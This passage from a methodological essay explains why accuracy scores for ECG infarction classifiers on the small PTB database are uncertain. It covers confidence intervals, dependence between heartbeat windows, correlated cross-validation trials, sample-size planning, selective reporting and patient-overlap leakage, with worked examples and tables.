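Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the database's small test set makes it "difficult to gauge the true robustness of the model", and they ask for access to a larger database. Neither this caution nor the selection of the best 20 trials appears in their abstract. When Gupta, Huerta and colleagues (2021) published the work in the proceedings of a biomedical engineering conference, the abstract still gave 99.43% and 97.83% as cardiologist-level results. Xiong and colleagues then listed 99.43% in their review as the network's accuracy, without mentioning the other 80 trials.

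## What a test set of about twenty patients can show

In a PTB test fold of about 15 infarction patients and 5 controls, each misclassified patient lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, so the highest possible accuracies are 100%, 95% and 90%. A missed infarction lowers sensitivity by 6.7 points, and a falsely flagged control lowers specificity by 20 points.

Chance also strongly affects a score on twenty people. If a classifier is right for 90% of all people like those in the database, the chance that it gets all twenty in a fold right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With a true accuracy of 95% the chance is 36%, and with 99% it is 82%. A perfect fold therefore fits an excellent classifier best, but it would not be very surprising from one that is wrong for one person in twenty.

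### How far a score can stray from the truth

Count each person as 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the true accuracy. The variance of one such result (its average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p). If the results are independent, their variances add up, so the number correct among n people has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n gives the accuracy and divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed accuracy and the true one:

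standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a classifier's true accuracy is 95%, the standard error of its measured accuracy on twenty people is 4.9 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

Researchers usually turn this into a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The textbook method assumes that the number correct is roughly normally distributed. The interval is the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the observed accuracy replacing the unknown p in the standard error formula. For 19 correct out of 20, this gives a range from 85.4% to 104.6%, which includes impossible values. For 20 out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and wrongly implies that testing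 twenty patients leaves no uncertainty about the classifier's accuracy.

This matters most for the scores that papers on the PTB database tend to report. A classifier with a true accuracy of 98% classifies all twenty people correctly 67% of the time. When it does, the normal formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%, which misses the true value. The formula's "95%" interval therefore contains the true accuracy only about 33% of the time.

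A larger sample or a score near 50% doesn't always make the normal interval reliable. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that when the true proportion is 50%, the 95% normal interval contains it 95.1% of the time for 17 cases but only 91.9% of the time for 40. The interval's reliability rises and falls as the sample grows because the number correct must be a whole number.

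### Wilson and exact intervals

The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. It computes the standard error from each candidate value of p rather than from the observed score s, and keeps every p that satisfies

|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. For a perfect score, the lower end is n / (n + 3.84), which is 83.9% with twenty people.

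The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, uses the binomial distribution itself, the distribution of the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Its lower end is the true accuracy at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have a 2.5% chance. Its upper end is the accuracy at which a result as bad or worse would have a 2.5% chance. When all n people are correct, the lower end L satisfies Lⁿ = 0.025, so

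L = 0.025^(1/n)

For twenty people, L is 83.2%. The table applies the three formulas to the invented fold from the first section, then to perfect scores.

| Correct outputs | Normal formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 people | 76.9% to 103.1% | 69.9% to 97.2% | 68.3% to 98.8% |
| 14 of 15 infarctions | 80.7% to 106.0% | 70.2% to 98.8% | 68.1% to 99.8% |
| 4 of 5 controls | 44.9% to 115.1% | 37.6% to 96.4% | 28.4% to 99.5% |
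| 20 of 20 people | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% |
| 15 of 15 infarctions | 100% to 100% | 79.6% to 100% | 78.2% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 controls | 100% to 100% | 56.6% to 100% | 47.8% to 100% |
| 52 of 52 controls | 100% to 100% | 93.1% to 100% | 93.2% to 100% |

For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a similar range from Bayesian statistics. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" because it usually contains the true value more often than the stated 95%. In the example of a 98% accurate classifier tested on twenty people, the Wilson interval contains the true value 94% of the time and the exact interval 99%. But the exact interval is guaranteed to contain it at least 95% of the time whatever the true accuracy, which is a reasonable requirement for a medical device. For perfect scores, the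 choice hardly matters except in the smallest groups, and Brown and colleagues adjust the Jeffreys interval for such scores to give it the same lower end as the exact one.

Medical data show the same pattern. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of test sets of various sizes from the outputs of 19 trained models on each of 12 image classification tasks. With 10 cases, the Wilson interval for accuracy typically contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while the normal interval did poorly and the exact interval was conservative. But the typical interval at 10 cases was about 50 percentage points wide, because no formula can make up for having so few patients.

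If a classifier gets all twenty patients in a fold right, the confidence interval for its accuracy starts at 83%. That is above the 74% baseline, so the classifier has almost certainly learned to tell the two groups apart. If it gets only 18 right, the interval includes 74%, so the result doesn't rule out baseline accuracy.

Specificity is far less certain. A classifier that clears all 5 controls in a fold may have a true specificity of 48%, which means flagging about half of all healthy people. Even if a classifier cleared all 52 controls in the database, the lower bound would be 93%, so it might still flag one healthy person in fifteen. (Cross-validation is the usual way to test all 52, and it complicates the interval further because a different model tests each fold.)

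Giving equal weight to the two groups makes the overall score less certain still. If accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and both have the same true value p, its variance on this fold is

¼ × (p(1 − p)/15 + p(1 − p)/5) = p(1 − p)/15

The twenty people then provide only as much precision as fifteen would in an ordinary accuracy score.

### Why more windows do not mean more patients

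Researchers may report thousands of test cases from a fold of twenty people by counting windows or single heartbeats. But the formulas above assume independent results, and one person's windows share the same heart, infarction and usually electrodes. If one patient's infarction barely alters the ECG, the network will probably miss it in all of that patient's windows.

Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which here is the correlation between the results (right or wrong) for two windows from the same patient. If ρ is 0, the windows are as informative as windows from different people. If ρ is 1, the classifier gets a patient's windows either all right or all wrong, so every window after the first adds no information.

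With m windows per patient, the variance of a patient's average result is

(p(1 − p) / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance that m independent results would have. The second, the design effect, is the number by which dependence multiplies that variance. Dividing the total number of windows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision.

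Twenty patients with 25 ten-second windows each, roughly what two or three long PTB records provide per patient, give 500 windows. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13, and the effective sample size is 500 / 13, or about 38. Dividing the same records into heartbeats, at 250 per patient, increases the test set to 5,000 cases, but the design effect rises to 125.5 and the effective sample size is still only about 40. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of patients divided by ρ, however finely researchers divide the records.

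| ρ | 500 windows are worth | 5,000 heartbeats are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 147 | 193 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The table uses the same ρ for windows and heartbeats, although it may differ between them. ρ is probably high when errors come from the patient's condition and lower when they come from temporary disturbances such as a loose electrode.

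Ignoring the dependence between windows makes a score look much more precise than it is. If the network classifies 490 of the 500 windows correctly, all ten errors might come from one person. A Wilson interval that treats the windows as independent runs from 96.4% to 98.9%, while one that uses an effective sample size of 38 runs from about 88% to 99.7%.

The same caution applies to Ahnaf and colleagues' single error in 7,000 images. Even with a perfect score on all 200 people in the infarction and control groups, the error rate could still be as high as 1.8%, whereas treating the images as independent would suggest a rate below 0.08%. Researchers can avoid the problem by combining each patient's windows into one output and counting patients. To keep a per-window score, they can estimate its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole patients, with all their windows, from the test set.

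### How many patients would be enough

The standard error formula also works in reverse. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, rearrange it to give the number of people needed for a chosen interval width. For sensitivity, the number of people with the condition is

n = P(1 − P) / (width / 3.92)²

where P is the expected sensitivity. The same formula gives the number of people without the condition needed for specificity. Whittle and colleagues generally suggest a width of 10 points or less.

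Suppose a hospital wants to test an infarction classifier and expects both sensitivity and specificity to be 95%. By the formula, it needs 73 people with infarction and 73 without to get intervals 10 points wide. If it expects 90% instead, it needs 139 of each. For intervals 5 points wide at 95%, it needs 292 of each.

The total number of people needed depends on how common the condition is. In a group with the PTB mix, where 26% are healthy, finding 73 controls takes 281 people. Mashiah and colleagues cite a 1.9% rate of infarction from a blocked artery among emergency patients with chest pain, so finding 73 such infarctions takes about 3,840 patients.

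Other work gives similar estimates. André and colleagues found that medical image classifiers typically need about 250 cases for a confidence interval 10 points wide. *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot, 2023) cites a typical figure of 10,000 cases for an interval 1 point wide. Many of the differences between published PTB scores are about 1 point.

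The reversed formula has the same weakness as the normal interval and gives too small a sample size when the expected score is near 100%. Whittle and colleagues calculate, in a worked example with a COVID-19 model, that 42 participants, 19 of them with the outcome, would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 98.8% with an interval 10 points wide. Yet if the model detected all 19, the exact interval would run from 82% to 100%. Whittle and colleagues warn that the normal approximation is unreliable in small samples and near the extremes, and they expect other requirements to raise the total in most studies.

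The exact interval is a safer starting point for claims of near-perfect performance. To put the whole 95% interval for the error rate below 1%, a classifier must classify at least 368 people without an error, since 0.99³⁶⁸ is just under 0.025. (A one-sided 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, requires 299.) With one error it needs 555 people, and with two it needs 720. These numbers apply to each group separately, so showing that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of infarctions and falsely flags fewer than 1% of healthy people takes at least 368 people with infarctions and 368 healthy people, whereas the PTB database has 148 and 52 respectively.

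Even these sample sizes are likely to be too small for planning a study. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.5% would classify 368 people without an error only 16% of the time. To have a 90% chance of showing that its error rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 3,300 people in that group.

### Sample sizes for external validation

The biostatisticians Richard Riley, Gary Collins and their colleagues have developed sample-size methods for external validation, in which researchers test a finished model on patients from a hospital, device or period that supplied no training data. An early rule of thumb came from Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015). In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, they resampled a large dataset to see how sample size affected the measured performance of six published models. They recommended at least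 100 people with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Other versions of the rule also call for at least 100 people without it. The whole PTB database has at least 100 people with the outcome but fewer than 100 without it, and a single fold has far fewer than 100 of either.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call such rules a starting point only, because the precision of a result also depends on the model and the patients. They calculate a separate sample size for each of four measures and use the largest:

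- the ratio of observed to expected cases, which shows whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall
- the calibration slope, which shows whether the predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough
- the area under the ROC curve
- net benefit, which weighs correct alarms against false ones at a chosen threshold

The first two measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes. Calibration matters if doctors are to read an ECG classifier's output as a probability of infarction, but it is hard to measure in small samples. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, with 100 patients in each. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated share who deteriorated ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies.

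For that model, they calculated that a new validation study would need 347 participants to estimate the area under the ROC curve, 423 to estimate the ratio of observed to expected cases, and 949 to estimate the calibration slope. The minimum was therefore 949 participants, of whom 408 would have the outcome.

Riley and colleagues advise calculating how wide the confidence intervals will be before using a dataset whose size is already fixed. For one PTB fold with 15 patients, 5 controls and an expected area under the ROC curve of 0.95, their formula gives a standard error of 0.061 and an interval about 0.24 wide. Reducing the width to 0.1 would take about 106 people in the same proportions. The formula is only approximate for so small a group, but one fold is clearly too small to distinguish a good classifier from an excellent one.

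All these calculations assume a value for the performance that the study is meant to measure. If the hospital in the earlier example recruits 73 patients with infarction because it expects a sensitivity of 95%, but the true figure is 90%, its interval will be about 14 points wide instead of 10. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single assumed value with a range of plausible values. Its method simulates many validation studies of a given size and records the width of each interval. A researcher can then choose a sample size that gives, for example, a 90% chance of a narrow enough interval.

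The group's latest work concerns a source of uncertainty that a larger test set cannot reduce. The usual interval treats the model as fixed and covers only the luck of which people are in the test set. But researchers also train the model on a limited sample, and a different sample would have produced a different model. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026), Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley split the variance of a performance score accordingly:

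total variance = variance between possible models + average variance from the test sample

In one case study, differences between possible models accounted for 12% of the variance in the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) but 78% of the variance in the calibration slope. Even an unlimited number of test patients would make the full uncertainty interval for the slope only about 12% narrower.

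The appropriate interval depends on the claim. A hospital buying a finished program mainly needs to know how that program performs, and the usual interval is enough for that. A paper claiming that a type of network can detect infarctions also makes a claim about the training process. For a network trained on about 160 people, the variance between possible models could be large, and researchers can estimate it only by training the network again on different people.

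## Variation across repeated trials and how to report it

Gupta and colleagues trained their two-lead network 100 times on the PTB database, and its accuracy averaged 94.67% with an SD of 4.04 points. This SD measures how much the accuracy depends on the way the researchers ran each trial, but not how much it depends on which patients happened to be in the database.

### Random starts, splits and patients

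Training starts from random internal values, so training twice on identical data produces slightly different networks. A new split into training and test sets usually changes the score more, because the network is trained and tested on different records. The third source of variation is the finite set of patients. If PTB had collected ECGs from another 200 people, all the scores would have shifted, no matter how many times the researchers retrained.

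The table shows which of these sources affect the spread of scores in each design.

| Design | Random start | Choice of split | Finite set of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split, many starts | Yes | No | No |
| Many random splits, new start each time | Yes, mixed with split | Yes, mixed with start | No |
| One run of k-fold cross-validation | Yes, mixed with split | Yes, mixed with start | No |
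| Several splits, several starts on each | Yes, separately | Yes, separately | No |
| Whole study repeated on new patients | Yes, mixed | Yes, mixed | Yes |

Gupta and colleagues used the first two designs. They said they trained so many times because of the random start, but when they varied only the start, on one split, the SD was 0.43. The corresponding variance, 0.43², is about 1% of 4.04². However, at least half of those trials scored 100%, which limited how much the scores could vary, and the start may matter more when the test cases are difficult.

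With the same 100 trainings, they could have measured both sources by drawing 20 splits and training five times on each. The variance among the five scores on a split, averaged over all the splits, estimates the start variance. The 20 split averages vary for both reasons:

variance of split averages = split variance + start variance / 5

Subtracting the last term leaves the split variance.

Most of the variation between splits probably comes from the small test fold. With about 45 records in the fold and a true accuracy of 94.67%, the choice of test records alone would produce an SD of about

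√(0.9467 × 0.0533 / 44.8) = 3.4 points

This estimate weights every record equally. If infarction and healthy windows count equally instead, as the paper's figures imply, the eight or so healthy records carry half the weight and the expected SD rises to 4.4. The observed 4.04 lies between the two estimates. Any classifier of this accuracy would produce a similar spread on a test fold this small, so the variation can be explained without supposing that a few networks trained badly.

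### Why a hundred trials are not a hundred samples

The 100 trials are not independent, because they all draw on the same 448 records. Any two training sets share about 80% of their records, and each record appears in the test fold about ten times. If the database contains unusually clear infarctions, they raise all 100 scores, and averaging does not remove the effect. Treating the trials as independent gives a standard error of 4.04 / √100, or 0.40 points, and a 95% confidence interval of 94.67% ± 0.8, but that interval does not account for the shared records.

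The ±0.8 is a reasonable estimate of how far the average might move if the team ran many more trials on the same records. It gives almost no information about how the classifier would perform on other patients.

Suppose each trial's score has variance σ², and any two trials have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average over T trials is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / T)

More trials shrink the second term but not the first. The trials also give no direct information about ρ, because the square of their SD estimates σ²(1 − ρ) on average, rather than σ². Correlation therefore makes the scores look less variable than they are and limits how much averaging can reduce the uncertainty in the mean.

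Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction. They built it on a lemma about averages of equally correlated variables, which gives the formula above. To use the formula they needed a value for ρ, and they took the share of cases held out for testing. The standard error then becomes

SD × √(1/T + test cases / training cases)

Gupta and colleagues used 10% of the records for testing and 80% for training, a ratio of 0.125. Their corrected standard error is 4.04 × √(0.01 + 0.125), or 1.48 points. The resulting interval of ±2.9 points runs from about 91.8% to 97.6%, well below the 99.43% the team got by averaging its best 20 trials. The next table shows what would happen with the same SD and other numbers of trials.

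| Trials | Uncorrected interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±2.5 | ±3.8 |
| 100 | ±0.8 | ±2.9 |
| 1,000 | ±0.3 | ±2.8 |
| No limit | ±0 | ±2.8 |

Without the correction, a team could make its result look as precise as it liked by leaving the computer running.

A direct calculation gives a similar answer. If all 448 records were independent test cases and the two groups counted equally, the interval around 94.67% would be ±2.7. But if the network gets each patient's records all right or all wrong, there are only 200 independent cases, and the interval widens to about ±3.5. So the corrected ±2.9 is probably still too narrow for a claim about patients.

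The correction also depends on a guess that the correlation equals the share of cases held out, which is about 0.11 here. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* that nothing guarantees this. If the true correlation were 0.3, the interval would be ±5.2. Still, the correction is far better than assuming no correlation, and it is easy to apply. The *PairedStatsCorrected* class in Weka, a widely available machine-learning toolkit, needs only a significance level and the test-to-train ratio as settings.

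### What cross-validation can estimate

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula for calculating the correlation from the scores, rather than guessing it, can be right on average for every kind of data.

Ten fold scores supply only two useful numbers, their average and their observed variance, which are not enough to estimate the scores' true mean, true variance and true correlation. An observed variance of 16 (an SD of 4 points) could come from uncorrelated scores with a true variance of 16, in which case the standard error of their average is 1.3 points. It could also come from scores with a true variance of 32 and a correlation of 0.5, in which case the standard error is 4.2 points.

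Results from different folds are almost certainly correlated, because in ten-fold cross-validation any two training sets share eight-ninths of their cases, and each test fold is part of the training set for all the other folds. Bengio and Grandvalet found in numerical experiments that simple estimators, which ignore this correlation, can "grossly underestimate variance".

The theorem rules out only an estimator that is unbiased for all distributions and uses a single ordinary run of cross-validation. Researchers can still get a useful estimate by making an assumption, as Nadeau and Bengio did, or by changing the design.

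Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, used simulations to measure how badly the usual 90% confidence interval for a model's error rate can fail. They fitted a form of logistic regression to simulated datasets of 90 cases, with 1,000 measurements per case. Only four of those measurements carried any information about the outcome. The intervals should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%.

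Bates and colleagues' remedy is nested cross-validation. The researcher holds out one fold, runs a complete cross-validation on the remaining data, and compares the resulting error estimate with the error on the held-out fold. Part of the gap is noise from the small held-out fold, which the researcher can estimate and subtract. The remainder, averaged over many repetitions, shows how far a cross-validation estimate tends to be from the true error. In many of their simulations, this method gave intervals with roughly the right coverage. It requires many more training runs, which is more practical for a small ECG network than for a large one.

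Bates and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, a cross-validated score is closer to the average accuracy of models trained on many other datasets of the same size than to the accuracy of the final model trained on all the researchers' data. Most readers would assume it estimates the final model's accuracy. In that setting, for a given set of input measurements, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error, so a dataset that happens to produce an unusually good model is no more likely to produce an unusually good score.

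The proof covers linear regression, not neural networks, but the distinction also applies to the PTB results. Gupta and colleagues' 94.67% is an average over 100 different networks, so it describes the training method better than it describes any one network.

### Two spreads that are too small

Gupta and colleagues' three-lead network had a reported patient-wise accuracy of 97.83%, with an SD of only 0.56 points over ten trials. Each test set held about 20 patients, and at that accuracy the choice of patients alone should produce an SD of about 3.3 points. The SD reported for the two-lead result is also smaller than expected, at 0.51 points rather than about 4.1.

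If the network had classified all of each patient's windows correctly or all of them wrongly, every score would have been a multiple of 5 points, and ten such scores averaging near 97.8% would have an SD of at least 2.5. The SD was 0.56, so the scores must be percentages of windows, with the errors spread thinly and evenly over the patients. An SD of 0.56 is about what 680 independent windows would give, but windows from 20 people are very unlikely to vary as independent windows would.

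The ten scores could be so close together because low-scoring trials were left out. Changing only the network's starting values between trials could also explain it, although the team reports training the three-lead network with "various train-val-test splits". Each score might itself be an average over several splits. A mistake in the split may also have put some patients in both the training set and the set used for scoring, which would raise the scores and bring them closer together.

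Selection seems the most likely of these, given how the team treated the record-wise trials. To settle the matter, a reader would need to check whether the public code draws a new split for each trial and fixes the random seed, how it assigns patients to sets, and which trials it averages.

The other case is *End-to-End Deep Residual Learning with Dilated Convolutions for Myocardial Infarction Detection*, by Iván López-Espejo, which reports an accuracy of 99.99% ± 0.02 (95% confidence interval). The data came from 174 people, 121 with infarction and 53 healthy. López-Espejo tested the network on five-second segments, using five splits with about 30% of the people in each test set.

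The five scores were 100%, 99.97%, 99.97%, 100% and 100%, with an SD of 0.016 percentage points. Dividing the SD by √5 and multiplying by 2.78, the usual factor for five independent scores, reproduces the ±0.02. A score of 99.97% corresponds to about one error in 3,300 segments, so each of the two imperfect test sets probably contained a single misclassified segment. The interval therefore measures how evenly about two errors were spread across five overlapping groups of patients. It also extends above 100%.

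Nadeau and Bengio's correction still leaves the interval too narrow. With a test-to-train ratio of 1:2, the interval grows only to ±0.04, because the correction multiplies an SD that is already close to zero. Intervals based on the number of people are much wider. Even if the network had classified all 174 people correctly, the exact interval for accuracy would start at 97.9%, and the one for specificity, based on 53 people, at 93.3%. Five random test sets of this size would together include only about 145 of the 174 people, so even these lower limits are slightly too high.

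The ±0.02 cannot be the uncertainty about new patients, because the gap between 99.99% and 97.9% is about 100 times larger. The network may still have performed as well as reported on these recordings.

### How researchers report uncertainty

These problems are common beyond ECG research. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 papers on image segmentation, the outlining of structures such as organs or tumours, from the 2023 edition of MICCAI, a major medical imaging conference. Of these papers, 54.8% reported no measure of variability, and only one gave a confidence interval. Among those that gave an SD, 61.7% did not explain how they had computed it. Meanwhile, 83.3% of the 221 papers claimed to outperform earlier methods.

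Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the missing intervals for the 77 papers that gave enough information. They could do this because the SD of the usual segmentation score, which measures overlap from 0 to 1, varies fairly regularly with the mean, a pattern they checked on 56 past competitions. The typical interval for the best method was 0.03 wide, while the typical gap between the best and second-best methods was 0.01. In 64.9% of the papers, the second-best method's average lay inside the best method's interval. The best method may still have been better, because both methods processed the same images and a direct comparison could be more precise, but few of the papers gave readers any way to judge this.

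Reporting a statistical test doesn't necessarily help. Zeng and colleagues searched leading biomedical journals for studies from 2020 to 2025 that used cross-validation to compare models, and found 1,875. Of these, 54% showed no clear sign of a test or a confidence interval. They then excluded more studies, mostly ones that described their procedure too vaguely or did not use fold-level results, which left 210. Of those, 204 (97%) used a test that wrongly assumes the folds are independent. The proportion was no lower in journals with stricter policies or in studies that shared their data and code. Zeng and colleagues report making the same mistake in some of their own earlier papers.

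They also measured how often the standard paired t-test finds a difference between equally good models. They took two copies of a dataset, independently scrambled the same share of labels in each, and trained the same algorithm on both. Neither model had a real advantage, so a test at the 5% level should have given a significant result 5% of the time. After one run of ten-fold cross-validation, the t-test did so about 19% of the time, averaged over 420 scenarios. After 30 repetitions of the cross-validation, the rate was 77%, and it kept rising towards 100% with more repetitions. Dietterich (1998) had already warned researchers never to apply this test to scores from several random train-test splits.

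The corrected t-test did much better but was not fully reliable. In one set of simulations with ten folds, its false alarm rate was clearly above 5% in 44% of the scenarios, while in an alternative set the rate stayed acceptable. Zeng and colleagues prefer their own test, SHARP, which repeatedly splits the data into two non-overlapping halves and cross-validates within each. The two results are then independent, so the correlation can be estimated instead of assumed. On the PTB task, though, each half would contain only 26 healthy controls. For small datasets, they consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative.

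In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025) studied how the numbers of folds and repetitions affect whether two models' accuracies differ significantly. They made each pair of models from one trained classifier, adding a random adjustment to get one model and subtracting it to get the other. On one dataset, going from one repetition to ten raised the share of "significant" differences by 49 percentage points. Some of those differences may have been real, because each adjustment stayed the same across all the runs and could by chance favor one model. But the corrected test's results also varied with the settings.

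They then compared five ordinary classifiers, testing each pair under 100 combinations of test and cross-validation settings. On the same dataset, almost every pair differed significantly under at least one combination, but no pair did under all 100. A researcher who tries several settings and reports the most favourable can therefore find an improvement between almost any two classifiers.

A finding can be true even if the test used to support it is invalid. As Zeng and colleagues stress, a large difference may remain significant under a stricter test, and cross-validated averages are still sound estimates if there is no leakage. An invalid test matters most when the differences are small, as they are among the top PTB scores.

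### The case for giving no interval

Strodthoff and Strodthoff chose not to report confidence intervals. They argued that with 20 or fewer patients in each test set, any interval would mainly reflect fluctuations due to the small sample. They also noted that the spread of cross-validation scores does not necessarily show how an estimate would vary on new data, and that there is no simple way to estimate this variance.

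The researchers trained five identical networks from different random starts and averaged their outputs. They did no tuning or model selection on the test data, and they declined to rank their two best designs, whose values of Youden's J were 0.827 and 0.828. This is more careful than most work on the database, and they were right not to present the SD of the scores from ten folds as a confidence interval. Averaging five networks reduces the variation from random starts but not the variation from having few patients.

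The paper's argument against intervals is weaker than its argument against that particular SD. Fluctuations from a small test set are part of the uncertainty, so they are a reason to report a wide interval. The interval can also use data from more than 20 people. Over ten folds, each of the 127 infarction patients and 52 healthy controls is tested once, so researchers can pool the results for all 179.

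If the reported rates are treated as shares of patients, the 93.3% sensitivity has a Wilson interval of about 88% to 96%, and the 89.7% specificity has one of about 78% to 95%. The normal approximation gives a J of roughly 0.83 ± 0.09. One of the recurrent networks, which process the signal step by step, had a J of 0.743, and the paper describes both convolutional designs as better. The gap of 0.084 is smaller than the margin of error on a single J. The averages alone don't confirm the difference, but a patient-by-patient comparison would be more precise and might do so.

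These intervals are the minimum width, because they treat the ten sets of networks as one fixed model. If they needed widening by a factor of 1.6, as in Bates and colleagues' example, the lower limit for specificity would fall to about 73%. An approximate interval with this limitation stated would have been more useful to readers than no interval, and nested cross-validation could have produced a better one.

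### A model report

For a good report on a dataset of this size, the researchers write down before training which patients they will include, how they will combine a patient's windows into one output, how they will choose the threshold and the leads, and on what grounds, if any, they will discard a trial. They may discard a trial because a computer crashed, but not because its score was low. They choose between designs using only the training and validation data within each fold.

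They then vary the data split and the model's random starting point separately, report every trial, and count patients. Zeng and colleagues ask researchers to report the number of folds and repetitions, the exact test, and how the fold results are combined, including how many values enter the test. The number of values matters because a study with 5 folds and 100 repetitions could enter either 100 or 500 into the same formula.

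The table shows how such a report might look for the usual PTB task. The results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| People | 148 with infarction, 52 healthy controls |
| Design | Ten patient-wise folds, five different splits, four starts on each |
| People per test fold | 14 or 15 with infarction, 5 or 6 controls |
| Runs reported | All 20, with accuracy from 89.5% to 95.0% and an average of 92.5% |
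| SD from random start | 0.9 points |
| SD from choice of split | 1.2 points |
| Sensitivity | On average 139 of 148 people, 93.9% (95% interval 88.8% to 96.8%) |
| Specificity | On average 46 of 52 people, 88.5% (95% interval 77.0% to 94.6%) |
| Limits of the intervals | They leave out variation from training on other patients |
| Selection | Leads and threshold chosen within the training folds, no trials discarded |
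| Final test | One network, chosen in advance and scored once on people not used before |

The SD from the choice of split is well below the 4.04 points in Gupta and colleagues' 100 trials because each run here covers all 200 people instead of one fold. Other researchers can use the two SDs to judge how stable the training is, while readers can use the patient-level intervals to get a first idea of how far the results might be from the truth. André and colleagues make the same distinction between the performance of a trained model and the variability of a whole learning procedure. Researchers who want to claim that their procedure works in general should add an interval from nested cross-validation.

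The final test is the hardest to provide. Setting aside a fifth of the PTB patients would leave only about 10 healthy controls for it. Even if the network classified all 10 correctly, the exact confidence interval for specificity would extend down to 69%, and the network would have trained on fewer people. Strodthoff and Strodthoff judged the database too small for separate training, validation and test sets of reasonable size, and these numbers support that judgment. It is better to use the whole database for development and look for the final test patients elsewhere.

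## Effects of patient overlap and of who is in the database

To measure how much patient overlap inflates a score, researchers have to keep the network the same and change only the split. Gupta and colleagues' record-wise and patient-wise results cannot establish the size of this effect, because the team appears to have selected among its trials. Several other groups have tested a single design with both splits, and their patient-wise scores are consistently lower.

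### One network, two splits

Most of these groups classify single heartbeats, cutting each record into windows of about one second, one per beat. In a beat-wise split, they assign each window to the training or test set at random. PTB patients have about 300 beats each, so nearly every test beat comes from a patient who also has beats in the training set.

In *Hybrid Network with Attention Mechanism for Detection and Location of Myocardial Infarction*, Fu, Lu and colleagues (2020) compared a beat-wise with a patient-wise split, using five-fold cross-validation for both. Their network had two tasks, detecting an infarction and locating it by choosing between "healthy" and five regions of the heart wall. They also list results that other teams reported for both kinds of split.

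| Network | Task | Beat-wise accuracy | Patient-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Detection | 99.93% | 96.50% |
| Convolutional and recurrent network, 2019 | Detection | 99.90% | 93.08% |
| Multi-lead residual network, 2019 | Detection | 99.92% | 95.49% |
| Fu and colleagues | Location | 99.11% | 62.94% |
| Multi-lead residual network, 2019 | Location | 99.72% | 55.74% |

For detection, the loss of 3 to 7 points means that errors became 50 to 70 times as common. The effect on location was larger. With a beat-wise split, choosing among six answers for location was hardly any harder than choosing between two for detection. With separate patients, Fu and colleagues' network got more than a third of the beats wrong on the location task. Its sensitivity for infarctions of the lower and side walls was 95% in one fold and 2% in another, and each fold held only four or five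 such patients. In the beat-wise folds, that sensitivity never fell below 99%.

Some of the loss has other causes. The network trained on only 60% of the patients in the patient-wise experiment, but on beats from all of them in the beat-wise one. The patient-wise folds were also uneven. Judging from the published scores, healthy beats made up about 7% of one test fold and 34% of another. The gap between the two scores is therefore an upper estimate of the effect of leakage in this experiment.

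A multi-branch network that Liu and colleagues published in 2018 seems to hold up much better, with accuracy in locating infarctions falling only from 99.81% to 94.82%. But Martin, Izquierdo and colleagues (2021) report in *Near real-time single-beat myocardial infarction detection from single-lead electrocardiogram* that Liu and colleagues trained on the first 32 beats of every test patient, about a tenth of each patient's beats. That would make sense for a bedside monitor that doctors adjust to one person, but not for diagnosis, because those 32 beats are already labelled with the patient's diagnosis. Martin and colleagues also report that the data for a multi-lead residual network, apparently the one in the table, were split by record rather than by patient.

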